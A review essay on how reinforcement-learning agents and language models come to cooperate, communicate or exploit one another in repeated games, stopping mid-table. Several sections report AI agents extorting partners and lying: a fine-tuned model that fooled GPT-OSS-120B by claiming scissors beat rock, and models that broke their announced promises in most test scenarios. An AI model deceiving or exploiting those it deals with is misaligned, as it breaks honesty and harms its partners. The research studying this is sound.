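Both cooks in Overcooked learn from the same team reward, so an agent that adapts well to its partner helps them both. A self-interested agent may use the same skill to exploit its partner. But Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) found in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* that training against varied opponents led self-interested agents to cooperate in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, without messages or a shared reward.

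Their game lasts 100 rounds. In each round, a player who cooperates loses 1 point and the other player gains 2. Two cooperators therefore earn 1 point each and two defectors earn nothing. If only one cooperates, the defector earns 2 and the cooperator loses 1.

Each learning agent played half of its games against another learning agent and half against a fixed strategy. A fixed strategy consists of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. The experimenters drew all five at random for each fixed-strategy opponent. The learning agents had to infer which kind of opponent they faced from its moves.

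Most of these fixed opponents give a player no reason to cooperate. A player loses 1 point by cooperating and gains 2 when the opponent cooperates, so cooperating raises its score only if it increases the opponent's chance of cooperating in return by at least 50 percentage points. Among random strategies that react only to the other player's last move, one in eight responds that strongly. The strategies in the pool also react to their own last move, so this figure is only a rough estimate for them. Half of the training thus mostly rewarded defection, yet the learning agents ended up cooperating with each other.

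### Two learning methods

Weis and colleagues got this result with two learning methods. One was advantage actor-critic (A2C), a standard method in which an agent estimates its future reward and becomes more likely to repeat actions that turn out better than expected. Each agent maximized only its own reward and treated the other player as part of the environment.

The other method, predictive policy improvement (PPI), is their own. It trains a network to predict how a game will continue, including the agent's own moves. Before each move, the agent uses the network to simulate the next 15 rounds and estimates the total reward Q(a) that would follow each action a. It then picks an action with probability proportional to

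p(a) × exp(β Q(a)),

where p(a) is the network's own prediction and β sets how much the estimated reward counts. The resulting games join the training data, so the next network learns to predict the improved behaviour, and the cycle repeats.

The published value of β is 0.01, which seems too low. Defecting against a player who always cooperates gains 1 point, which at that value would raise the odds of defecting by 1% per cycle, or about 35% over all 30 cycles. The agents in the paper adapted far more than that. The 0.01 may be the value of 1/β rather than β, or the rewards may have been on a different scale.

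PPI began with 200,000 games between random fixed strategies, and each of the 30 cycles added 20,000 more, for 800,000 in total. A2C seems to have needed far more games. Its agents were still learning to cooperate after 70,000 updates with a batch size of 4,096, or about 287 million games if each update used a new batch. PPI had reached a similar point after about 360,000 games, although its simulations mean that each move requires more computation.

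### Learning-aware agents

The method simplifies earlier work on learning-aware agents, which take into account that their behaviour affects what other agents learn. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) had such agents play against naive learners in a Prisoner's Dilemma with the same payoffs. A naive learner updates its weights after every batch of games and remembers only the current game. A learning-aware agent remembers the whole series of games and updates only at the end, so it can discover that being generous early makes the naive learner more cooperative later.

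Giving each move the right credit is difficult. If the naive learner updates on B games at a time, a single move has only a small effect on the update, but the update changes all B games that follow. Meulemans and colleagues therefore credit a move with later rewards from the whole batch and scale down the reward from the current game to match. When they trained the same network with an older rule that gives too much weight to the current game, the whole group ended up defecting.

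With the corrected rule, learning-aware agents extorted naive learners, getting them to cooperate on unfair terms. But when two agents that had learned extortion trained against each other, they became cooperative. Learning-aware agents also came to cooperate with each other in groups that included naive learners. In groups of only learning-aware agents, they kept defecting against each other, because none of them could watch another agent learn between games and discover that its own behaviour affected the other's learning.

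Meulemans and colleagues use this to explain LOLA, a 2018 method in which each agent simulates its partner's future updates. After a few updates, the simulated partner still resembles the real one, which is also trying to extort, and the agents learn to cooperate. After many updates, the simulated partner behaves like a naive learner, so both agents learn to extort and earn little from each other.

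The approach also worked in a game with more complicated actions. Two agents collect apples, which grow faster if either one spends time cleaning a river. Each agent can also temporarily freeze the other. Learning-aware agents trained in a mixed group shared the cleaning more evenly and froze each other less often than agents trained by the older methods.

These methods require naive learners and a memory that spans many games. Weis and colleagues avoid both requirements by having each agent adapt on two timescales. Within a game, the agent changes its behaviour in response to the moves so far, while its weights stay fixed. This in-context co-player inference makes the agent act much like a naive learner. Between games, ordinary weight updates teach it how to influence an opponent that adapts in this way.

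### How extortion becomes cooperation

To test this explanation, Weis and colleagues trained agents in three steps. They first trained a PPI agent only against random fixed strategies. It learned to identify an opponent's strategy during the game and switch to the best response.

They then froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to extort the frozen one. To see how extortion can work, suppose an extorter always defects after its opponent defects, and cooperates 75% of the time after its opponent cooperates. The opponent loses 1 point each time it cooperates and gains 0.75 × 2 = 1.5 points on average in return, so its best response is to keep cooperating. The opponent then earns 0.5 points per round and the extorter earns 1.25.

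In the same experiment with A2C, the extorter also earned about 1.25 points per round, though its irregular play suggests a more complicated strategy. The PPI extorter earned about 0.9, which is less than the 1 point it would get from mutual cooperation but still the larger share of the reward.

Finally, Weis and colleagues trained two extorters against each other. Two copies of the simple 75% strategy would slide into defection, because each returns only part of the other's cooperation. Yet either copy would gain by cooperating more, since giving up 1 point brings back 1.5. Learning therefore pushes both towards cooperation. The PPI agents followed this pattern, drawing more cooperation from each other within a game, which the weight updates then reinforced. The A2C agents also moved towards cooperation at first, but on some random seeds they later fell back into mutual defection.

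In the mixed pool, all three steps happen together. The fixed strategies keep the agents responsive to their opponents' moves, which lets two learning agents influence each other. Partway through training, the agents tried to extort each other early in a game and cooperated more as it went on. Once they identified a fixed strategy that did not reward cooperation, they mostly defected. The agents therefore did not learn a general preference for cooperating, and would presumably exploit a player who cooperated unconditionally.

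### Training without variety or uncertainty

Weis and colleagues also trained learning agents only against each other. These agents ended in mutual defection and earned nothing, whereas cooperation would have earned each of them 1 point per round, or 100 points over a full game.

The same collapse occurred when they kept the fixed strategies but identified each opponent at the start, so variety alone was not enough to prevent it. The agents received the five probabilities of a fixed strategy, or a string of zeros if the opponent was another learning agent. With this information, an agent can learn one policy for fixed opponents and another for learning agents, and no longer needs to adapt during the game. Its games against learning agents then become much like training without the fixed strategies.

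Both results held for A2C and PPI, with ten random seeds. The PPI test without fixed strategies also replaced the 200,000 preparatory games with random sequences of actions, so it changed two things at once, but the A2C test did not have this problem. It would be useful to know how few fixed opponents are enough, since half of all games is a large share to play against them.

Weis and colleagues also prove that PPI has a stable point under standard mathematical assumptions. At such a point, small changes to an agent's network would not improve its predictions of the games that its own behaviour helps produce. They do not prove that the agents cooperate there, so the evidence for cooperation comes from the experiments.

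### How far this is a curriculum

The pool contains both learning agents and fixed strategies throughout the main training, with no planned order, although the learning agents become harder opponents as they improve. The only separate stage is PPI's preparation on games between fixed strategies. A2C reached cooperation in the mixed pool without that preparation, so not every method needs it.

The three-step experiment is closer to a curriculum because the opponents change in a fixed order: random strategies, a frozen agent that adapts, and then another extorter. With A2C, training in this sequence was less stable than training against the mixed pool, where the agents converged on cooperation. But the mixed training also used twice the learning rate and ten times the bonus for random exploration, so mixing may not be the reason it was more stable.

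The result therefore supports training with varied partners more than training with them in a particular order. The Overcooked study that reversed the order of the teammates could not isolate the effect of order either.

### Language models and exploitative partners

Weis and colleagues expect their approach to suit large pretrained models, which already adapt to their context and learn from diverse data. Their own agents were much smaller, with recurrent networks of 128 units. Studies that fine-tune language models in social dilemmas have used different methods and shown that the ability to influence a partner can also worsen cooperation.

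In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) fine-tuned copies of the two-billion-parameter model Gemma 2. Two copies trained as ordinary learners ended up defecting against each other in the Prisoner's Dilemma, earning 1 point each per round. The researchers then replaced one of them with a shaper, which updated its weights only after its opponent had updated several times. The shaper earned 3.96 points and its opponent 0.10.

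The opponent could have earned at least 1 point per round by always defecting. The shaper had cooperated often enough during training to keep the opponent cooperating, and then gradually stopped. Garcia Segura and colleagues got similar results with opponents that initially cooperated about 75%, 50% or 25% of the time. But they trained a new shaper for each type, so no single shaper faced all three.

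Shaping can also help both players. In a two-player Stag Hunt, ordinary learners averaged 1.30 points per round, and nine out of ten runs ended with both hunting hare. With a shaper, both players earned about 3.96. In a Prisoner's Dilemma where mutual cooperation gave the shaper its highest reward, the opponent earned 2.86 points instead of 1. But designing such a reward isn't simple. Rewarding the shaper for the sum of both players' payoffs shifted the equilibrium to one where the shaper cooperated and its opponent defected.

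Piche and colleagues, who used Advantage Alignment to teach language models reciprocity, also varied the opponents by having the model play an earlier version of itself in half of the training games. Without the Advantage Alignment term, these older opponents did not prevent greedy play in any of the three games. When the researchers kept the term, removing the older opponents made a large difference only in a game about dividing items, where the average payoff fell from 111.4 to 82.7.

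The opponents were very different from those in Weis and colleagues' work, which may explain why the results seem to conflict. Earlier versions of a model that is becoming greedy are probably much alike, so the model gains little by learning to tell them apart. Random fixed strategies can differ more, since some might reward cooperation while others ignore or even punish it. Training language models with ordinary reinforcement learning against a pool of random fixed strategies would show whether this difference matters.

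Piche and colleagues also paired their trained models with greedy players. They measured average payoffs per round in the item-splitting game and in another where players had private values and could send messages:

| Players | Item splitting | Private values and messages |
|---|---|---|
| Two Advantage Alignment models | 109.8 each | 41.6 each |
| Two greedy players | 82.5 each | 27.5 each |
| Advantage Alignment against greedy | 82.0 against 86.5 | 26.2 against 30.0 |
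| Cooperator against greedy | 68.3 against 141.7 | 17.5 against 50.6 |

In both games, an Advantage Alignment model earned little less than greedy players earn from each other, while a cooperator earned much less. The models also exploited cooperators, earning 134 points against 102.7 in the item-splitting game.

A harder test is to pair the model with a partner trained to exploit it. Piche and colleagues froze their trained models and had a new model learn to maximize its own payoff against them in the game with messages. The new model learned to cooperate, because greedy play provoked retaliation. When they trained a model against GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model set to a low reasoning effort, it learned to exploit GPT-OSS-120B after about 50 training steps. The winning hand in this game entitles a player to more of the coins, and one of the model's tricks was to claim that scissors beat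 rock, which GPT-OSS-120B accepted.

On one H100 graphics processor, a training run with Advantage Alignment took about 6 hours for the Prisoner's Dilemma, 12 for item splitting and 48 for the game with messages. Eight runs of each come to 528 hours. Teaching reciprocity this way took about as long as ordinary reinforcement learning, but it required information about the other player's rewards during training, which separate companies might be unwilling to share. Weis and colleagues' agents learned only from their own observations and rewards.

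### Carrying cooperation into new games

Piche and colleagues trained a separate model for each game, so their results don't show whether a model that learns reciprocity in one game will use it in another. In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) fine-tuned a language model in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with rewards based on moral principles, and found that some of the strategies it learned also worked in several other simple games. The same kind of training could make a model unlearn a selfish strategy.

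*Pedagogical Games* reports transfer between less similar tasks. Fine-tuning a model with moral rewards on games described only in numbers reduced harmful actions by up to 35% in interactive environments with unrelated content. Training on repeated public goods games had this effect, but training on two-player reciprocity games did not. The complexity of the training games also had to match the model's ability. The choice of source task therefore matters here, as it did for the written lessons that led Madmoun and Lahlou's players to defect.

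Both studies reward agents directly for moral behaviour, which makes cooperation easier to teach but changes the agents' objectives. A model trained this way might keep cooperating with an opponent that exploits it, so the next step should be to test it against such an opponent, as Piche and colleagues did with theirs.

Other studies fine-tune models on examples instead of rewards. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) used examples generated from mathematical descriptions of a selfish agent and a moral one. In a trust game, the moral agent invested and repaid at high rates. But in an ultimatum game, where one player proposes a division of money and the other can reject it, both agents always offered an equal split. That offer can be sensible for a selfish agent that expects lower offers to be rejected, so identical behaviour can come from different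 motives.

Liu and colleagues found that training on public goods examples raised cooperation in three other games, but the transfer was not always stable. In the Traveler's Dilemma, between 12% and 25% of runs still collapsed into undercutting at three of the six history lengths they tested. Agents cooperated almost completely in most runs and hardly at all in a few, so an average can obscure these failures.

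The earlier finding that longer histories often reduce cooperation is also a problem for applying Weis and colleagues' mechanism to language models. The mechanism depends on agents learning from the history that cooperation benefits them, but many language models seem to treat the history as a reason for distrust. *Coopshift* (2026) compared 21 versions of models from seven families, taken before and after successive stages of standard training, and concluded that the later training makes this loss of cooperation worse. A language model may therefore need training in repeated games before its ability to adapt helps it cooperate.

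Success in small games with fixed payoffs may also be a poor guide to how agents negotiate with strangers. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest that tested language-model agents in unfamiliar social situations such as haggling and labour disputes. Each agent was placed sometimes in a group made up mostly of its own copies and sometimes alone among strangers. The agents did moderately well at negotiation but struggled when they had to persuade others or enforce a norm. Contestants could change only the code around a language model, not its weights, so the contest did not test fine-tuning. Its unfamiliar partners and situations would be a good test for models trained to cooperate in matrix games.

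## Reinforcement learners that must develop their own messages

The agents that Weis and colleagues trained could signal only through their moves. A separate message channel does not help such agents at first, because they lack the shared language that language models start with and must agree on a code while still learning the task. *Deep Learning Agents and the Emergence of Compositional Languages* (Bailey, Child and Weyde, 2026) reviews research on how agents develop such codes.

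### Why useful messages go unrewarded

Foerster, Assael and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate the difficulty with a small game. A sender sees a random bit and can pass one symbol to a receiver, which is just enough to convey the bit. The receiver sees another random bit and then picks one of two actions. Both players get +1 if the action is the right one for that combination of bits and −1 if it isn't.

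For communication to work, the sender's symbol must depend on its bit, and the receiver must respond correctly to the symbol. Neither is true at the start. While the receiver ignores the symbols, it is right half the time, so the sender's average reward is 0 with either symbol and it has no reason to prefer one. The receiver, in turn, loses nothing by ignoring the symbols while they are random. This is Farrell and Rabin's babbling equilibrium, and these learners' symbols have no literal meanings that could help them escape it.

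Random exploration may eventually produce a sender and receiver whose habits match. But if a sender tries a useful symbol and the receiver misreads it, the low reward makes the sender less likely to use that symbol again.

### Passing the receiver's error back to the sender

Foerster and colleagues compared two ways for agents to learn a code for communicating. In the first, RIAL, an agent uses Q-learning to choose its messages, as it does for its other actions, and has to discover good messages by trial and error.

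The second, DIAL, connects the agents' networks during training by feeding the sender's message, a continuous number, straight into the receiver's network. Neural networks learn from gradients, which show how a small change in each number would change the error. The gradient of the receiver's error passes back through the message into the sender's network, so the sender learns whether a slightly higher or lower number would have improved the receiver's prediction of its reward.

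This removes the deadlock in the small game. The sender's average reward is the same for both symbols, but the gradient also depends on what the receiver saw and did in each game. The gradient's contributions therefore no longer cancel out, and the sender can learn.

After training, the agents can send only 0 or 1. DIAL prepares them by adding random noise to each message during training and squeezing the result into the range from 0 to 1. The noise blurs intermediate values, so the network learns to send values near 0 or 1, and rounding them after training loses little information.

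The method requires one designer to train both networks together. It also adjusts the sender's messages to reduce the receiver's error. This suits agents that share a reward but is harder to justify when their interests conflict.

### Three prisoners and a switch

The main test was a riddle about prisoners in separate cells. Each day the warden takes one of them, chosen at random, to a room with a light switch. The prisoner sees the switch, can change it, and can announce that everyone has visited the room. The team scores 1 point for a correct announcement, -1 for a false one, and 0 if nobody makes an announcement before time runs out. The time limit is six days for three prisoners and ten days for four.

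The switch carries one bit, which is enough for three prisoners. In the code that DIAL found, after the second day, "off" means that one prisoner has visited the room and "on" means that two have. A prisoner visiting for the first time turns the switch on if it is off and makes the announcement if it is already on. Each prisoner must remember whether it has already visited and keep track of the day.

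Without the switch, the prisoners can simply make the announcement on the last day, without knowing whether everyone has visited. All three prisoners have visited by then 74% of the time, so this strategy earns 0.48 points on average. An observer who knew about every visit would earn 0.74, because they would stay silent in the other games. Announcing on the last day therefore earns about 65% of the maximum with three prisoners, and about 72% with four.

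With three prisoners, both RIAL and DIAL found an optimal strategy within 5,000 games and did much better than agents without a channel. DIAL was fastest when all the prisoners used copies of the same network. With four prisoners, this version of DIAL was again the best, while RIAL agents with separate networks did no better than agents without a channel. Part of the difficulty is the number of possible strategies, which is 4^88,572 for a single prisoner in a ten-day game.

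Foerster and colleagues also gave each of two agents a picture of a handwritten digit and asked each to identify the other's digit after exchanging four one-bit messages. Four bits can distinguish 16 cases, enough for ten digits. DIAL learned a binary code for the digits, while RIAL failed to learn the task.

### Curricula for learning to communicate

The same researchers had already trained agents on the switch riddle with a curriculum. In *Learning to Communicate to Solve Riddles with Deep Distributed Recurrent Q-Networks*, Foerster, Assael and colleagues (2016) raised the maximum number of prisoners whenever the agents came close to the best possible score. With four prisoners, most runs approached 90% of the score possible with full knowledge, but some did no better than announcing on the last day.

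They used the same kind of curriculum for a riddle about hats, with up to 20 prisoners. The prisoners stand in a line, each seeing only the hats in front, and must name the colour of their own hat in turn, starting at the back. In the best strategy, the first speaker uses its answer to show whether it sees an odd or even number of blue hats. The others can then work out their own colours from the hats they see and the answers they hear.

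With three or five prisoners, the first speaker followed this code every time. With eight, it did so 79.6% of the time, and with 12 or more, about half the time, the rate expected from guessing. The larger teams still scored close to the best possible result, so they must have found a different code, probably one that spread the information over several answers.

The paper does not compare these results with training on the largest group from the start. DIAL later solved the switch riddle, and its published algorithm has no curriculum, so staged training may have been convenient but unnecessary for that riddle. The hats riddle with 20 prisoners is more likely to require it.

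Curricula are also common in the traffic junction task, a standard test for learned communication. Cars follow fixed routes through an intersection without seeing one another. Each car decides when to brake and can broadcast messages. The penalty for a collision is 10 points, and each car also loses 0.01τ points at every step, where τ is the number of steps it has been on the road.

*Learning Multiagent Communication with Backpropagation* (2016) introduced the CommNet method and trained it on this task in three stages of 100 epochs each. The chance of a new car arriving at each step was 0.05 in the first stage, rose to 0.2 during the second, and stayed there for the third. The easy version also raised the maximum number of cars from three to five.

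Starting with light traffic, where cars can usually drive on without crashing, probably prevents them from learning to stand still. A car that stays on the road for 40 steps loses 8.2 points in total, less than it would lose in one collision. In heavy traffic, cars that crash often early in training may therefore learn to keep braking, and would then have little use for messages about crossing.

*Learning when to Communicate at Scale in Multiagent Cooperative and Competitive Tasks* (2018), which introduced the method IC3Net, credits a curriculum with making training succeed on the hard version of its traffic task. No published experiment appears to measure this effect by training the same agents with full traffic from the start, so the claim that the curriculum was necessary rests on the researchers' experience.

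The benefit of messages is better documented. In *Learning to Cooperate and Communicate Over Imperfect Channels* (2023), messages greatly increased the share of games without a crash in a version of the task that also used a traffic curriculum. They lengthened training from about 30 minutes to as much as an hour.

However, a communication channel does not guarantee success. *Learning Individually Inferred Communication for Multi-Agent Cooperation* (2020) reports that in the hard version, cars that did not communicate succeeded in 48.1% of games, while cars using IC3Net succeeded in only 40.5%. TarMAC, which lets receivers give some messages more weight than others, reached 89.2%. In the medium version, IC3Net and the cars that did not communicate were about equal, at 78.1% and 79.2%.

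### Current methods and limited bandwidth

Most of these methods let agents keep sending lists of numbers after training. CommNet averages the lists from all the agents. Newer methods mostly use attention, in which a receiver's network calculates how much weight to give each message. The agents usually choose actions based on their own observations and the messages they receive, while a central network with access to every agent's observations helps evaluate those actions during training.

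Some researchers avoid invented codes. *A MARL Centered Reference Architecture for Large Language Model Augmentation* (2026) describes a 2025 method by Toquebiau and colleagues that trains agents to put their observations into language defined by people. These agents worked better with new partners than agents that had developed their own codes.

In theory, cheap talk costs nothing to send, but robots have to share a limited radio link. *Robust and Efficient Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that most methods assume instant, reliable communication with unlimited bandwidth. To compare methods under the same limit, Canesse, Goupil and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Communication from Policy*, give every agent a budget β and require

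σ × k × d ≤ β.

Here d is the number of values in a message, k is the number of rounds of messages before each action, and σ is the share of the team that receives them. With a budget of 64, an agent can send 64 values to everyone once, 32 values twice, or 128 values to half the team.

This formula changes the interpretation of some earlier results. In *TarMAC* (2018), a second round of messages raised success in the hard traffic task from 84.6% to 97.1%, more than larger messages did, but it also doubled the bandwidth.

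Canesse and colleagues argue that many methods handle small messages badly because of how their networks are built. The same list of numbers serves as the message and as the agent's own summary of the situation, so shortening the message also leaves the agent with less information for choosing its action. Their method, SLIM, keeps a full summary for the agent and makes a separate, compressed version to send. These are the shares of traffic games without a crash at the largest budget, 64:

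| Method | Easy | Medium |
|---|---|---|
| CommNet | 31.2% | 77.0% |
| IC3Net | 85.8% | 80.6% |
| TarMAC | 65.5% | 71.0% |
| CommFormer | 84.5% | 96.0% |
| SLIM | 99.3% | 97.2% |

Canesse and colleagues then reduced the budget in steps to a single value per agent. SLIM's success in the traffic task fell slightly at the tightest limits, while most other methods declined much more. The study did not include silent agents, so it doesn't show how much a single value helps compared with no message.

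The older methods' scores should also be treated with caution. CommNet succeeded 31.2% of the time in the easy version here but 99.7% in the TarMAC paper. Its results varied widely between the four training runs, so learned codes may be quite sensitive to training details.

SLIM was also tested in a hunt for stationary prey, where keeping a record of past messages helped agents except at very small budgets. Across all experiments, about 600 training runs took more than 5,000 hours on H100 graphics processors, or over eight hours per run. The budget β leaves out delays, lost messages and competition for the radio channel, which a real team would also face.

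Agents can also save bandwidth by sending fewer messages. In *Bandwidth-Efficient Multi-Agent Communication through Information Bottleneck and Vector Quantization*, Farooq and Iqbal (2026) compressed messages and added a gate that controls when agents send them. They report that this cut bandwidth use by 71.4% and that agents scored 181.8% higher than without communication.

### Negotiating with conflicting interests

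The agents in each of these teams want the same outcome. Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues tested what happens when agents want different things in *Emergent Communication through Negotiation* (2018). Two agents divide a pool of peppers, cherries and strawberries, with up to five of each. Each agent has its own value for each type, from 0 to 10 per item, and cannot see the other's values.

The agents take turns proposing a division, and on each turn the proposer can also send a string of symbols that have no meaning at first. Either agent can accept the other's latest proposal, which ends the game. If they do not agree within a randomly chosen limit of 4 to 10 turns, both get nothing. In some versions the agents can see each other's proposals, and in others they have to rely on the symbols or get no information from each other.

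Self-interested agents learned from the value of their own share, while prosocial agents learned from the sum of both shares, which makes it a shared reward. Cao and colleagues trained each pair on 64 million games and repeated the experiment with 20 random seeds. The scores are the agents' combined value as a fraction of the highest possible:

| Agents | No channel | Cheap talk only | Cheap talk and visible proposals |
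|---|---|---|---|
| Self-interested | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Prosocial | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.92 |

Cheap talk did not help the self-interested agents. One or the other took all the items, at random. Giving the whole pool to one agent yields about 73% of the best total on average, since a random value averages 5 and the higher of two random values averages about 6.8. The agents achieved 0.75 of the best total, which is close to what they would get without negotiating. They did divide the items fairly when they could see each other's proposals, which were binding once accepted.

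The prosocial agents had little room to improve. If one agent keeps only the types it values at 5 or more and leaves the rest, the pair gets about 93% of the best total without exchanging any information. Cheap talk removed most of the remaining loss, raising the score from 0.95 to 0.99. Adding visible proposals lowered it to 0.92, and Cao and colleagues suspect that the agents got stuck using the channel that already had a meaning.

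The content of the messages fits these scores. Cao and colleagues trained a separate network to predict the agents' private values from the messages, against a baseline of 20% accuracy. For prosocial pairs, its accuracy was 81% for the second agent's values and 26% for the first's, so the second agent had become the speaker and the first the listener. For self-interested pairs, its accuracy was 21% for the second agent and 25% for the first, and most messages repeated a single symbol.

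A prosocial agent that played with a community of ten partners, half of them prosocial, developed useful messages in only one arrangement. Even there, its partners did not share a language. The patterns of symbols differed from partner to partner, with correlations between −0.23 and 0.27.

Cao and colleagues conclude that cooperation seems necessary for language to emerge. They also suggest that the agents failed partly because they had no memory of earlier games, so a liar faced no later punishment. *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020) cites other early work, by Jaques and colleagues, in which ordinary cheap talk also failed among self-interested agents in social dilemmas.

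*Emergent Communication under Competition* (2021) shows that, contrary to the earlier conclusion, agents can learn to communicate without being fully cooperative. In a modified sender-receiver game, agents with partly conflicting interests learned to communicate using standard algorithms, and they communicated more when their interests overlapped more. This agrees with the economic theory that Cao and colleagues cite, which rules out informative cheap talk only when the players' interests differ enough.

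### Testing whether messages change behaviour

A message can reveal what the sender will do without affecting any other agent. Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, distinguish positive signaling, where messages relate to what the sender sees or does, from positive listening, where messages change what the receiver does. They found that most measures in use detected only signaling.

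They trained two agents on matrix games with partly conflicting interests. Both agents saw the payoffs, which changed at random every round, and could exchange a symbol before acting. A common measure of signaling, speaker consistency, adds up

p(a, m) log [ p(a, m) / (p(a) p(m)) ]

over every combination of the sender's action a and message m. It is 0 when the message gives no information about the action. With two equally common actions, it can be at most 0.69.

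In games with two actions per player, speaker consistency averaged 0.202, so the agents seemed to be announcing their plans. Lowe and colleagues then replaced every message with a random symbol before the other agent saw it. The messages could no longer influence the receiver, yet speaker consistency was almost unchanged at 0.198. When they gave each agent separate networks for actions and messages, speaker consistency fell to 0.028.

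The signals were a by-product of using the same network to produce actions and messages. The network learns to represent situations differently when they call for different actions, and this difference also affects its messages. When Lowe and colleagues left the message part of the network untrained, speaker consistency was still 0.171. Receivers had little reason to use the messages, because they could already predict the other agent's action about as well from the payoffs.

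Lowe and colleagues recommend changing only the message and measuring how much the receiver's choice of action changes. In 89.3% of the two-action games, this influence was within 2% of its minimum, the value it takes when messages have no effect. With eight actions, the figure was 99.9%.

By this standard, the private values that Cao and colleagues decoded from the messages are evidence only of signaling. The prosocial agents' higher score with cheap talk is better evidence of listening. Lowe and colleagues conclude that agents are communicating if adding a channel raises their reward, but they don't require a higher reward, since agents may find another way to coordinate.

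They warn against the reverse test, removing messages from agents that trained with them. Neural networks often fail on unfamiliar inputs, so performance may drop even if the messages carried no useful information. This makes the results of *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026) harder to interpret. Its agents each control some joints of a simulated robot. They practised with messages inside a learned model of the task, and in one set of runs acted without them in the task itself. On one robot, the reward rose from 1,574 with messages to 1,657 without them, but on another it fell from 2,527 to 982. The paper suggests also training agents without messages in the learned model, which would show whether the second robot needs communication or its agents had only come to depend on it.

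## False messages and broken promises among language models

Unlike learners that have to invent a code, language models can mislead one another from the first message. Madmoun and Lahlou's players had little reason to do so in the Stag Hunt, where one-word messages took mixed groups from no cooperation to 96.7%. In *Byzantine Cheap Talk*, published in June 2026, Aya El Mir, Martin Takáč and Salem Lahlou put a liar into the same game. ("Byzantine" is a computing term for a part of a system that may do anything, including deceive the other parts.)

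### A player that always says "stag"

The liar was a short script that broadcast "stag" and hunted hare in every round. In each game it replaced one of the four players, chosen at random. The players came from the same four model families as before: Mixtral, Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek. Each condition had 20 games of five rounds.

Without a liar, all four players hunted stag in 77% of rounds, give or take 13 percentage points. That is well below the earlier paper's 96.7%, but that paper doesn't make clear whether its figure is the share of rounds in which everyone hunted stag or the share of individual choices. In the new games, 89% of individual choices were stag. These games were also longer, and cooperation fell from 98% of choices in the first round to 85% in the fifth. It averaged about 92% over the first three rounds, so the extra rounds explain only part of the difference. El Mir and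 colleagues also set the temperature to 0 instead of 0.7, so the models' answers varied less.

A stag hunt needs all four players, so one liar guarantees a group success rate of 0%, whatever the other players do. How often the other three chose stag is more informative. The rate was 98% in the first round, 43% in the second, and between 27% and 43% after that. With two liars, the rate for the other two fell from 100% to 23%.

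The fall was the right response, since only hunting hare could earn points against this script. Each choice of stag gave up a certain 3 points. The three honest players hunted stag half the time and averaged 1.5 points per round, half of what they could have earned by always hunting hare.

The average combines very different results from different models. Once the liar had betrayed them, Mixtral and DeepSeek hunted hare for the rest of the game in all 32 cases, while Qwen and Llama did so in only 5 of 28. Mixtral and DeepSeek averaged 2.42 points per round, about what a player earns by losing the first round and then hunting hare four times. Qwen and Llama averaged 0.45. In the fifth round of one game, after four failures, Qwen still wrote that the cooperative words "might indicate a growing trust among the players".

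El Mir and colleagues call this gap an "alignment tax", meaning that models trained to be cooperative may be easier to exploit. They acknowledge that the model families differ in too many other ways to identify training as the cause. A model's behavior can also change with the number of players. GPT-4o gave up after a betrayal in every four-player game where it faced the liar, but in fewer than half of the games with five or six players.

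Giving up on stag quickly loses points when the liar sometimes keeps its word, and a player cannot know after a single betrayal which kind of liar it faces. In another condition, the scripted player always said "stag" but hunted hare half of the time. If the other three had always hunted stag, the group would have succeeded in half of the rounds and each of them would have averaged 5 points. Instead, their stag rate fell from 97% to 48% over the game, the group succeeded in 12% of rounds, and they averaged 2.37 points, less than the 3 they would have earned by ignoring each other and hunting hare.

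### Hidden messages and hidden players

El Mir and colleagues also ran games without a liar in which players saw only some of the messages. In the ring arrangement, each player saw the words of two neighbours. In the star, a central player saw everything and the others saw only the central player's word. Some prompts described these limits and others did not mention them. The figures are the share of rounds in which all four players hunted stag:

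| Messages each player saw | Prompt described visibility | Prompt did not mention it |
|---|---|---|
| All | 70% | 100% |
| Two neighbours' (ring) | 5% | 100% |
| Only the central player's (star) | 0% | 80% |

Players in the silent ring did not see one of the other players' three messages, yet they still cooperated in every round. El Mir and colleagues conclude that the missing information did little harm and that the damage came from how the players reasoned about what they could not see.

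However, the silent prompts also left out the number of players, which seems to matter even when no messages are hidden. In the ordinary game, where the prompt gave the number, all four players hunted stag in 77% of rounds. In the silent version with full visibility, they did so in every round. The two prompts appear to differ only in whether they mention the number of players.

The prompts that described the limits also included an instruction to consider what unseen players might have said, followed by a leading question, "Is it safe to cooperate?" In a game where hunting hare is the cautious choice, that question alone might make a model more likely to choose hare.

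The silent players' record of earlier rounds left out the hidden players' moves as well as their words. A player in the ring saw two partners and had no hint of a third, so it probably had no doubts about the missing player to overcome.

Even so, the gap between 5% and 100% in the ring is much larger than the 23-point difference that accompanied the missing player count, so knowing about the limits, or reading the question about safety, probably did reduce cooperation. A cleaner test would state the number of players in both versions and describe the limits without asking whether cooperation is safe.

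El Mir and colleagues warn that telling agents how their network is built can undermine coordination. But keeping them uninformed works only while the hidden players cooperate. If a hidden player hunted hare, an uninformed stag hunter would get 0 points and see nobody who could have caused it.

They also placed a liar in the star and told the players about the limits. The honest players chose stag 13% of the time when the liar was in the centre and 28% when it was at the edge, compared with 50% when everyone saw every message. The paper concludes that the two problems multiply each other. However, players in the star chose stag only 24% of the time even without a liar, so a liar at the edge did no measurable extra harm.

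### Promises assigned to the models

The script was programmed to lie. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models break promises without being instructed to. (This is a different team from the Shi and colleagues who developed CURO.) Nine models, mostly from 2025, played six games with three to five players. They departed from their announced actions in 56.6% of scenarios.

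Only one model played in each scenario. It read the rules, an action that it had supposedly announced, and a summary of what the other players had announced. Then it chose its real action in private, with instructions to maximize its own payoff. The researchers sorted each broken promise by its effect on the player and on the group, assuming that everyone else kept their word:

| Kind | Player's payoff | Group | Example | Rate when available |
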